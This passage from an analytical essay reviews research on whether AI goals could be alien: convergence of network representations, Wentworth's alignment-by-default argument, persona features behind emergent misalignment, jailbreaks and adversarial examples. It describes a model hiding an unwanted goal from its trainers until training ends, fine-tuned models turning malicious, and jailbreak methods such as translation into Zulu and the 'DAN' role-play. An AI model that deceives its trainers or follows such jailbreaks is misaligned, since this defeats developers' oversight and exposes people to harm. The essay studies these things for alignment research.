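Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and that there was little evidence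 that their overall layouts converge.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that this comparison changed two things at once. Shared neighbours are a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores distances, by finding each network's minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs) and counting the links that two trees shared. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size.

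They then gave less credit to a shared link if the networks disagreed about its relative length. At one setting, where a 10% disagreement removes about 60% of a link's credit, the average neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. A harder test was bound to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that agreement also grew less with model size as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

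A month later, Shi and colleagues disputed both this conclusion and the earlier one. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score. The remaining links overlapped more than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

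They also found that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA. The level CKA reaches by chance varies from layer to layer, and the shuffling procedure in effect subtracts the highest one, which may come from a different layer than the best match. After the correction, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA family of language models but barely changed in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the best one, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They consider global convergence an open question.

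That seems right, partly because the trends are fragile. The LLaMA test covered only three model sizes, too few for statistical significance. In a third model family, normalising the activations differently reversed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in shared neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92. The evidence that vision and language models agree to some extent is much stronger than the evidence for any trend in that agreement.

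### Broad categories and fine distinctions

In a set of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Two networks can then agree because there is no closer match. Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours in larger collections. With 15 million images and captions, the agreement score between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car.

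Scores fell much less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, which still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. So the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the fall in agreement between vision and language models. That agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of its size. The two kinds of model group items into similar broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

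Poor captions might have explained the gap, since "a red car" leaves out most of what is in a photograph. Koepke and colleagues tried increasingly long descriptions of images from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Agreement improved, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Even then, the networks' rankings of how similar all the images were to each other agreed only 51–58% as well as the rankings of two vision models did.

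Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but attribute part of the fall to the method. With more images to search, the ten nearest neighbours are closer, and small differences between networks matter more at those distances. In their own test, using 64 times as many images reduced the typical score for vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085, but hardly changed the score for copies of one language model trained from different random starts. This fits the view that networks trained on the same kind of data share fine structure, while those trained on different kinds share mostly coarse structure.

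Coarse agreement may be enough to recognise what a goal is about. If an AI wants more cars, a person who found the relevant concept inside it would probably recognise that the concept has to do with cars. But a goal is expressible only if a statement of it stays accurate in new conditions, where fine distinctions matter. Wentworth's imagined AI, which keeps "humans" around by replacing them with something in the same category that takes fewer resources, would agree with us that nearly everyone alive today is human, so a neighbour test on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal that its concept differs from ours.

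### Agreement before training

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that language models were less alike after training than before. They studied 16 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. In a comparison of 14 of the models, the average CKA, a measure of how similar two networks' representations are, was 0.612 for trained networks and 0.864 for versions with random weights. If similarity came from learning about the world, training should have increased it.

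Usama and Chang's main results don't use the correction for chance, and their models have many more dimensions than there were problems, so chance may have inflated both CKA values. But chance hardly affects the shared-neighbours measure, which was also higher for the untrained networks (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435). A more likely explanation is that untrained networks of similar design preserve similarities already in the text, such as the wording of questions from the same test, and that training then makes each network emphasise different things.

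A high similarity score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same concepts. Comparisons between vision models and language models are less open to this objection, because a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" share almost no surface properties that could lead untrained networks to represent them similarly.

Usama and Chang also split each network at the first layer whose activations let them predict better than chance whether the network's answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They infer that language models take in a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently. The difference is too large to dismiss, but some of it may come from how the models express an answer, since the late layers also prepare the output and the models have different vocabularies.

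The same study suggests that networks can share information without using it. A simple classifier trained to predict from one model's activations whether its answers were correct was 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the classifier relied on changed only 1.5–5.5% of the models' answers. The classifier's small advantage over guessing makes this weak evidence about correctness in particular. Still, it raises a problem for any argument that uses similarity scores to draw conclusions about goals, because a goal concept has to affect what the system does, and the scores also count information that the system doesn't use.

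### Single features and translation between models

Networks may agree more specifically than these scores suggest, because some individual features recur across them. Huh and colleagues describe the "Rosetta neurons" that Dravid and colleagues reported in 2023, which are single neurons that respond to the same visual pattern in a range of vision models. This finding doesn't establish what proportion of features recur.

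Most features don't correspond to a single neuron, so researchers look for them with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, the list would match the network's own concepts. But Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that different sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same network. Two networks could therefore have the same concepts even if their lists differ, and a researcher who finds "paperclip" on a list can't assume that the network itself treats paperclips as a distinct category.

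There is a mathematical reason to expect some of this variety. Suppose a network computes its output as W × h, where h is the list of activations and W is the final layer of weights. Multiply h by any invertible matrix V, and W by the inverse of V, and the output stays exactly the same:

(W V⁻¹)(V h) = W h

Both versions perform the task equally well, although their distances and directions differ. Shi and colleagues studied this in a simple network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. With plain training, none of 48 pairs of runs had nearly identical similarity tables, however much data they used. The random starting weights determined the result. With weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably when trained on about 4,000 examples or more.

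In this network, mild weight decay, which favours small weights, produced convergence, but more evidence about the world didn't. This fits Wentworth's argument that learners need some reason to summarise the facts in the same way. Larger networks trained on images were less sensitive to weight decay. With 250,000 images, separate runs agreed on neighbours even without it, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

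Translation is a more demanding test than comparing scores. A text embedding is the list of numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text, and Jha and colleagues showed in 2025 that embeddings can be translated from one model to another without any examples of the same text in both. The method relies on cycle consistency, which means that translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original. Translation without examples can only work if the two sets of embeddings have similar and fairly distinctive shapes. The problem is like matching two unlabelled maps of the same country. Evenly scattered towns could be lined up in many ways, but an irregular pattern of towns leaves few good fits.

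Koepke and colleagues mention this work among the results that people take as evidence of convergence, and object that such results come from restricted settings and don't scale to realistic collections of images and text. The objection is weaker for pairs of language models, which kept much of their agreement in Koepke and colleagues' own tests. For an AI that learned from text, successful translation is some evidence that its concepts are arranged like those of other text models, but it doesn't show whether people have those concepts.

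### Agreement with people

The concepts that machines share limit how alien their goals could be only if humans have those concepts too. Huh and colleagues cite experiments in which vision networks had similar representations of images that people judged to be similar, even when the networks weren't trained to imitate human judgements. They also cite evidence that activity in trained networks resembles brain activity.

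*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from this that if brains and networks are both approximating the same reality, whatever brings networks closer to one another should also bring them closer to brains. Confirmation would be stronger evidence than agreement between two language models, because brains are built differently and learn differently. But it wouldn't show how much of the similarity comes from the world and how much from human culture, since the networks learn from what people say and photograph.

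ImageNet offers a less direct comparison, because people chose and named its 1,000 categories. Koepke and colleagues averaged the images in each category and compared how networks arrange the categories. Vision and language models had a rank correlation of 0.79, while the least similar pair of vision models had 0.94. Models trained on images and models trained on text therefore arrange these human categories in much the same way. This is the best evidence here that networks acquire everyday human concepts for objects, at least roughly.

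But a test built from human categories can't find any others. If a vision model also sorted images by some property people have no word for, its arrangement of cats, cars and pianos could still look normal. Such extra concepts matter little to someone who wants to give an AI a human goal, but the goal an AI already has could be about one of them. Image classifiers do rely on some properties that people can't see.

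Objects are also an easy case. The pictures and captions in these studies mostly concern things a camera can record, so they provide little information about whether a network's concept of fairness or consent resembles a person's. Those words are certainly in the training text, but nobody can infer how closely the network's meanings match a person's from a matching arrangement of dogs and cars.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a more basic objection, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose part of an animal's brain becomes active when the animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in bad light. We could say that the activity represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents "dog, or horse in bad light" and is always right. A record of what triggers the activity fits both descriptions. Similarity scores are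 calculated from such records, so two networks could match perfectly and we still wouldn't know what either represents.

Landau and Keren direct this objection at the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality, but it applies even more clearly to goals. A system that seeks dogs and one that seeks dogs or badly lit horses would behave alike until the second could control the lighting and satisfy its goal with horses. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the system uses a representation and what counts as success or failure in that use, which comparing activations leaves out.

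### The effect of shared training data

Networks might agree because people made the data they all learned from. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories, and Usama and Chang cite experiments in which overlap between datasets and tasks made networks more similar. Captions and photographs also aren't independent views of the world, because people tend to photograph things they have names for, put them in the middle of the picture, and then mention them in the caption.

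Training networks on different datasets doesn't remove the problem. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers joined the early layers of a network trained on photographs of objects to the later layers of one trained on photographs of places, and the combined network still worked well. This shows that networks don't need identical data to learn compatible features. But people had assembled both datasets for human purposes, and the two networks had similar designs.

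The general form of the natural abstraction hypothesis covers a wide variety of learners, including ones that have never encountered anything made by people. Almost none of the evidence here concerns such learners. Wentworth's argument about babies had a similar weakness, since parent and baby have the same kind of brain. To separate the influence of the world from that of human data, researchers would need to train networks on records that people had little part in selecting, such as automatic sensor readings, and then check whether human categories appeared. If they did, that would support the general hypothesis much more strongly than convergence between another pair of language models.

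For language models, however, the same objection is a reason to expect human concepts. Someone who writes "the jury thought he was lying" is using the concepts of a jury, a belief and a lie, and the next sentences depend on them. A network predicts those sentences better if it keeps track of the same things. Training on human text therefore rewards a network for learning human concepts, whether or not every possible mind would form them, so an AI could have them even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false.

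This reason applies only as far as human data shapes the system. It's strong for a model that has learned mainly by predicting text, and weaker for one that then learns a lot by trial and error in tasks where no person's description affects the reward. The network may also have other concepts alongside the human ones, since text contains many regularities that its writers never noticed. A network can also give the right answers about a concept while storing it as disconnected fragments, which neither a neighbour score nor CKA is designed to detect.

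## How training attaches a goal to a concept

A network can represent something without pursuing it. Detectives have a detailed concept of murder but don't want more murders. A language model needs concepts of both fraud and honesty to predict text, because people write about both, and learning to predict doesn't make it favour either. If an AI has goals, some part of its training must have attached them to particular concepts. Whether convergence limits how alien those goals can be depends on how this attachment works, and on what a goal attaches to when training fails to attach it to the intended concept.

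### Prediction first, then feedback

Wentworth gave an early account of the process in *Alignment By Default*. He asked whether ordinary machine learning, with more data and computing power but no special effort at alignment, could produce a system that pursues human values. He put the chance at about 10%.

Wentworth's account begins with a network that learns to predict the world, including the people in it. He gave a probability of about 70% that networks trained this way would end up with a simple embedding of human values, meaning that a few neurons or a direction in the activations would pick them out. Evolution assembled those values from a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but he argued that evolution made trees a jumble too, and networks still represent "tree" simply. He expected "human" to be a natural abstraction in the same way, with human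 values as one part of it, much as a branching pattern is part of what we know about a kind of tree.

Then people train the system further with feedback, which is always a proxy for what they want. People who rate answers, for example, reward whatever looks good to them, so a system that learned to predict the ratings perfectly would have learned what looks good. Wentworth hoped that a system might instead use the concept of human values it already has. That concept explains most of the ratings, whereas the system would still have to build a model of the rating process. If the ratings are noisy enough, it may never learn that a model of the rating process fits them better. It would then be using, in his words, "an actual model of human values as a proxy for our proxy".

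Suppose that raters' approval differs from the intended target in one case out of fifty, and that raters press the wrong button 40% of the time. In 1,000 ratings, approval and the target disagree about 20 times, and the ratings match approval in about 12 of those cases and the target in 8. That difference could easily be luck. A concept unrelated to either would disagree with approval about 500 times, and the ratings would match approval in roughly 300 of those cases and the unrelated concept in 200, which is very unlikely to be luck. So 1,000 noisy ratings can rule out nearly every concept except the target and concepts close to it. After 100,000 ratings, approval and the target have disagreed about 2,000 times, and the ratings match approval in about 1,200 of those cases and the target in 800. A learner that can model approval then has good reason to switch to it.

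Wentworth says that the feedback has to be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal how people produced it. He concedes that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. Developers who keep collecting feedback to improve a system will tend to gather enough to reveal how people produced it. He also says that most training objectives are so bad that even a little data distinguishes them from human values, so developers would have to find a workable one by trial and error.

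For these reasons, he gave this later step only a 10–20% chance, assuming the network already had its simple embedding. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%. He roughly halved that estimate for the long run, in which AIs design their successors.

### The things people value, and values themselves

Many readers took the 70% to mean that human values are a natural abstraction, which is close to what the post says. Wentworth later explained that almost everyone he had talked to about it had missed the distinction between values and the things people value. He was fairly confident that the things people value, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that values themselves are, because they vary more across cultures than the category "tree" does. In another discussion he said that the 70% had been for the things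 people value, and that he had since raised it to at least 85%.

*Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that values are natural. Even creatures that cooperate by adopting some of one another's aims can differ in how many they adopt, how long they stay patient, and how they guard against cheats. Human kindness is one combination of these traits, and it depends on details of our ancestors' surroundings and of the human brain.

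The correction makes alignment by default seem harder, since a system could have every concept that human values refer to and still lack a simple concept of the values themselves. It does much less to weaken the claim that an AI's goals can't be very alien. An AI with the goal of covering the Earth with cars would have none of our values, but its goal would concern something people care about and would take one sentence to state.

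### Where a miss would land

We can think of feedback as choosing from a list of concepts the network already has. If there are 100,000 concepts and each yes-or-no answer rules out half of those that remain, 17 answers are enough to single one out, because 2^17 is about 131,000. A short list would also explain how babies learn "apple" so quickly. One reviewer of Wentworth's post made the same point in terms of learning theory, saying that a target that is complicated to describe from raw data may be simple to describe with features the network has already learned, and then it takes fewer labelled examples to learn.

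If the feedback doesn't single out the intended concept, it will probably single out another one on the list of natural concepts. Wentworth believes that this list is sparse, meaning that there usually aren't many good concepts very close to one another. If so, a system that misses human values will end up with some other natural concept, rather than human values plus a small random error. He gave the example of a system trained on what people call ethical on Twitter. He thought a concept related to signalling, or showing off one's virtue, would probably fit that feedback better than ethics would.

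A reader of the post thought such misses were likely. An AI that predicts people extremely well will have a concept of human values, if there is one, but also concepts of what various groups of people say about values. Those concepts will fit the feedback better, because feedback consists of what people say. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected alignment by default to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. In the invented example, the target's only advantage was that the learner already had a concept of it, and that advantage disappears if the learner also has a concept of approval.

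This is bad news for anyone who wants the AI to have human values, but it supports the claim that there is a limit to how alien the AI's goals could be. "Do what the raters will approve of" and "do what people say is right" could both lead to disaster, but both can be stated briefly in human concepts. A network trained on human text will probably have both concepts, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false.

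### Is the list really sparse?

Another commenter on the post, who agreed with much of it, expected naturalness to be a matter of degree. Neither human brains nor image networks seem to have a concept of "a head or a thumb but no other body part". Anyone can form that concept after reading the phrase, but it is among the last ideas that would occur to someone looking at a picture. The commenter could imagine a continuum of concepts between this one and "tree", which would leave room for goals that are only slightly off target. Small errors like this one are often easy to describe, but they become a problem when a goal contains many of them.

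Sparse concepts also don't guarantee sparse goals, because a goal can combine several concepts. Picking out one concept from 100,000 takes 17 answers, a pair takes about 33, and a set of 100 takes only about 1,140. Developers often have far more feedback than that. If training gave the system a goal built from 100 concepts, each with its own weight, the goal couldn't be stated briefly, even if all 100 were human concepts. The sparsity argument therefore also needs the premise that training tends to produce goals made from few concepts. That is plausible when feedback is too scarce to specify a complicated goal, but less so after long training on varied tasks.

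Sparsity also doesn't prevent training that misses the intended concept from attaching the goal to one that people lack, if the network has such a concept and it happens to fit the feedback.

### Does a well-understood target make deception easier?

Wentworth expected deception, though not necessarily deliberate lying, to be the main way his route would fail. Developers who try many systems and keep the ones that seem to work select for systems that look good to them, whether or not those systems are good. If a system ends up with the goal of looking good to its developers, that goal is expressible.

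Deliberate deception is a bigger problem for the sparsity argument. Suppose a system has acquired a goal its trainers wouldn't like, and can foresee that they would change the goal if they noticed it. The system can use a precise concept of what the trainers want to work out how to behave until training is over. Feedback then no longer selects among goals, because a system with almost any long-term goal would behave the same way. The goal could be strange, and further feedback wouldn't move it towards anything on the list.

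A system has to acquire an unwanted goal before it can protect it. If the system has a good concept of the intended target from the start, feedback may attach its goal to that concept before it can plan to protect a different one. The same concept can therefore make both honest success and deception more likely. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the system first acquires its goal or the ability to plan ahead, and we can't determine that from the sparsity argument.

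### Carlsmith on concepts that come early

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that a language model probably understands "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" well before developers start to shape its motives, because it first learns from a vast amount of human writing. He made the argument shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, in reply to a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange, inhuman drives. They often compare training with natural selection, which rewarded our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced creatures who want many other things. Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't have attached human motives directly to genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until quite recently.

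He grants that a system can understand these concepts without caring about them. He claims only that concepts which exist early are more likely to structure the system's motives. That seems right and fits the picture of feedback selecting from a list. Like the earlier argument from human text, his claim applies less to a system that learns mostly by trial and error.

Carlsmith adds that when current models misbehave, it is mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as trying to finish a task, trying to be helpful, slipping into a different character, or having a drive towards power or survival. He says he has not seen any especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of an alien goal, though he warns that this could change fast. He also complains that people who count strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard often fail to count ordinary good behaviour in new situations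 as evidence to the contrary.

Even so, he thinks it quite plausible that anyone who really understood how current systems make decisions would find their motives strange, and that more powerful systems will be at least as strange. He says a model's reasoning in published transcripts from scheming tests by OpenAI and the research group Apollo gave him a creepy impression of an alien mind. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because he sets a lower standard for safety. He thinks an AI needn't share our long-term aims if it reliably turns down chances to go rogue, and that an odd collection of motives might be enough for that. But he concedes that it is harder to predict how such motives will apply in a new case, and he calls relying on them in machines smarter than we are extremely dangerous.

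### A maze agent with two targets

Behaviour alone rarely shows which concept a goal has attached to, so some researchers have looked inside networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a small network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

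Several of the network's internal channels tracked the position of the cheese, so the network represented the cheese even though it didn't always go to it. The researchers concluded that the network pursued more than one goal. Both goals are easy to state, as is the habit of running to the right that another agent learned in the game CoinRun. But this is weak evidence about larger systems, because the researchers chose the network knowing that it pursued an unintended goal, and a maze with one piece of cheese offers few other things to pursue.

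### Characters as ready-made targets

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that further training on insecure computer code made OpenAI's language model GPT-4o give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Training on incorrect advice has the same effect. When GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money after training on bad advice about car maintenance, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

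At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide its activations into 2.1 million candidate features. They then compared each feature's average activity before and after the harmful training, on 44 prompts likely to bring out bad behaviour, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations h while it was running:

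h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Wang and colleagues kept the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment. Strengthening them made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening them made the misaligned models behave better.

The strongest of the ten features responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. Their explanation is that the model learned many characters from its original training text. Training on new data with bad answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that makes those answers more likely. The model also picks up the character's other bad habits.

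This is the best support so far for the idea that when training misses the intended concept, it picks out another one the network already has. Training strengthened a familiar kind of villainous character in the model, though it could have taught the model only to give bad advice about cars. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with reinforcement learning, where a grader gave the model only a single number for each answer. Because a single number carries so little information, they suggest that general misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

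However, different training data produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no mixture matched the effects of any single feature. For example, strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. A mixture of a few such features might still have a short description, but it is less tidy than a single concept from a list.

A character in a chat is also different from a goal that a system pursues through a long plan. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove almost all of the bad behaviour, which suggests that the harmful training hadn't attached anything very firmly.

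*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) reported similar results for four open models. Training on harmful medical, legal or security advice made the models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17–35% of the time. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature connected with "evil" characters raised the rate from near zero to 62%, a higher rate than the harmful training produced.

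Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation. Further training on these documents didn't make the models coherently malicious, but training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did, in up to about 10% of answers. They suggest that this kind of training may just attach an existing character to the role of assistant rather than create a new one. That would illustrate the difference between having a concept and pursuing it. But the models had learned to answer questions, and web pages don't fit that format well, so the comparison doesn't show why the results differed.

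### The argument from jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A forum post from February 2026, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that jailbreaks are evidence against the idea that training easily attaches goals to human concepts. "Don't help people cause serious harm" is a simple rule that is common in training text, and developers have reinforced it for years with strong commercial reasons to succeed. If training readily attached behaviour to available concepts, it should have done so for this rule.

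Yet people have gotten models to give forbidden answers by translating a request into Zulu, rephrasing it in the past tense, encoding it as symbols or hiding it in a file. Anyone who understood the rule would see that a recipe for nerve gas is equally harmful in Zulu. The post concludes that models understand the rule but have learned narrow proxies for it, which produce the right refusals only in conditions like those in training.

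This challenges the sparsity argument more directly than it challenges Carlsmith's claim about early concepts. The target was on the list, but what was learned instead looks more like a patchwork of cues about language, format and wording than a neighbouring concept such as approval. One commenter noted that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak often makes it much less effective, which also suggests that details matter for reasons people can't easily name.

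The same commenter offered two explanations that are less damaging. In some jailbreaks, the user asks the model to play a character without any rules, such as "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"). The assistant may still have the right rule, but another character is answering. Wang and colleagues' results give this some support, because the toxic persona feature is strongly active on jailbreaks of this kind. In other jailbreaks, the user lies to the model. In a well-known case, a user claimed that his late grandmother used to sing him to sleep with a recipe for napalm. A model that believes this may be applying a moral rule but misjudging the facts, by concluding that repeating the recipe will comfort him and do no further harm.

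*Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* also objects that clever users design these prompts to make a model act against its training, much as con artists get people to act against their values. That is a fair reason not to treat every jailbreak as a sign of a hidden goal. But none of these replies explains why translating a request into Zulu should work, since the translation adds no new character or false story.

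Jailbreaks show fairly clearly that training can attach a behaviour to something narrower than the available human concept, but they show less about goals. Refusing a request is a single decision, and a system can make it by reacting to a few cues. A system that pursues something through many steps and changing circumstances has to keep track of what it is pursuing, and a few surface cues may not be enough for that. Even then, it may follow different targets in different situations, as the maze agent did.

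### Finding the features that have names

Carlsmith notes that the evidence from inside models has serious selection effects, because researchers publish the features they can interpret. If half of a model's motives depended on features nobody could describe, reports about "toxic persona" and "sarcasm" features might look much the same as they do now.

For each kind of harmful training, Vetter and colleagues listed the 200 features whose activity had increased most and the 200 whose activity had decreased most. Most had no obvious connection with alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular words. The researchers then read automatically written descriptions of the features and picked about 30 per model, prioritizing features whose descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Only about 20% of the chosen features could make a model coherently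 malicious, and a feature's rank in the list didn't predict whether it would.

As a check, they also steered 50 features chosen at random from the same lists in three of the models. At the best setting for each feature, these produced misaligned answers 0.2% of the time or less on average, compared with 2–5% for the features they had picked. So the features without suggestive descriptions didn't have the same effect, at least when steered one at a time. This test could still miss a motive spread across many features.

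Wang and colleagues relied less on names to select features, because they steered with all 1,000 candidates before interpreting the ten strongest. The descriptions of most of the ten help explain their effects. But they describe one feature as responding to miscellaneous fiction and another to first-person narrative, and it isn't obvious why strengthening either should make a model malicious. They also acknowledge that their case was easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a grader could readily detect it, and the harmful training was brief and narrow.

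Both groups used another model to grade the answers for kinds of wickedness that people recognise. They also set aside incoherent answers or limited how many they would accept. This is sensible in a study of malicious behaviour, since steering a model too hard produces nonsense. But behaviour that served a goal with no human description might also look like nonsense to the grader, and these methods would then have excluded it.

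## Goals built on features people do not perceive

Image classifiers give the clearest evidence that a network can rely on something people don't notice. Since about 2013 researchers have known that a change too small for people to see can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the change often works by altering patterns that people can't see but that really do distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions caused by too little data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

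### Patterns that predict without being visible

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and shift f so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the right sign:

E[y × f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an opponent has made the most damaging change δ to each image, chosen from changes too small to notice:

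E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature is non-robust if it passes the first test but fails the second. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and whiskers over an equally predictive feature that people can't see.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they limited the change to an amount that, if spread evenly across the picture, would alter each colour value by less than 1% of its range. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They did the same with ImageNet photographs of nine groups of animals.

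| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the animal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class given the next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because in that training set everything a person could see pointed consistently to the wrong label. A network that learned only from visible features would have got nearly every test photograph wrong. On CIFAR-10 the new network was right 43.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing, and it gave the label paired with the visible features in training only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues altered the pictures using a network that ignores non-robust features, the two figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The network that scored 43.7% must therefore have relied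 on the invisible changes.

The new networks also did fairly well on a separately collected set of test photographs, so the features weren't just quirks of one collection. The features might still come partly from how people take, shrink and store pictures.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the invisible features. They first used adversarial training, in which a network must correctly classify altered pictures throughout its training, so it cannot rely on features that an attacker can reverse. They then made a replacement for each photograph by adjusting an unrelated picture until this network's second-to-last layer responded to it as it had to the original. An ordinary network trained on the replacements classified 85.4% of normal test photographs correctly. It still classified 48.2% correctly under an attack that cut the accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs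 from 95% to 4.5%. Since both networks were trained by the ordinary method, much of the vulnerability must come from the photographs.

Adversarial examples often fool networks they weren't made for. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks on ResNet-50, which suggests that different networks pick up many of the same non-robust features. However, Preetum Nakkiran built some adversarial examples that don't transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

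Networks can converge on features that people don't use, so agreement among networks and agreement between networks and people are separate parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis. A high similarity score between two networks includes their agreement on such features.

### Nine hundred weak clues

A small calculation shows why a good learner would use features like these. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. One visible feature, ear shape, gives the right answer 95% of the time. There are also 900 faint texture features, each of which averages 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, so any one of them alone is right only 54% of the time.

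The sum of the 900 faint features averages 900 × 0.1 = 90, with a standard deviation of only √900 = 30. The sum is therefore typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. About 270 of the faint features would be enough to match the ears' accuracy. If the classifier combines all the evidence optimally, the ears can change its answer in only about 0.6% of cases.

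If every faint feature shifts by 0.2 towards "dog", the sum for a cat falls by 180, from an average of 90 to an average of −90, and the faint features then indicate "dog" for 99.87% of cats. Each shift is a fifth of the ordinary noise, and the shifts together are a seventh of the typical total difference between two pictures of cats. They have a large effect on the sum because they all point the same way, while the noise mostly cancels out.

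A single feature can have the same effect if it varies very little. If a faint tint differs by 0.05 between cats and dogs but varies by only 0.01 within each group, a classifier using only the tint would be right 99.4% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two bell-shaped clusters of data. The vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance measure that determines which changes count as small and the one that fits how the data vary. Adversarial training gives the network a blend of the two measures.

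A classifier only has to get the sign of the sum right, but an agent that wanted the sum to be as high as possible would keep raising it. If the agent could only choose among ordinary cat pictures, this would do little harm. The best of 1,000 would score about 187 and the best of a million about 236, and both would still be pictures of cats. But an agent that made its own pictures could raise all 900 features at once. Raising each by 1, the size of its ordinary noise, would bring the sum to 990. Changing the ears from a dog's to a cat's adds only about 29, so the agent would accept a dog's ears if that let it raise every faint feature by another 0.04.

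The agent's pictures might look like grey static, or like a sofa with a slight grain. Someone could describe the goal as "whatever this network scores highest as a cat", but that description wouldn't let them predict what the agent would make without running the network. A description that did would have to specify the 900 features. The goal is therefore alien, even though the agent acquired it by learning to recognise cats.

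### Differences that networks ignore

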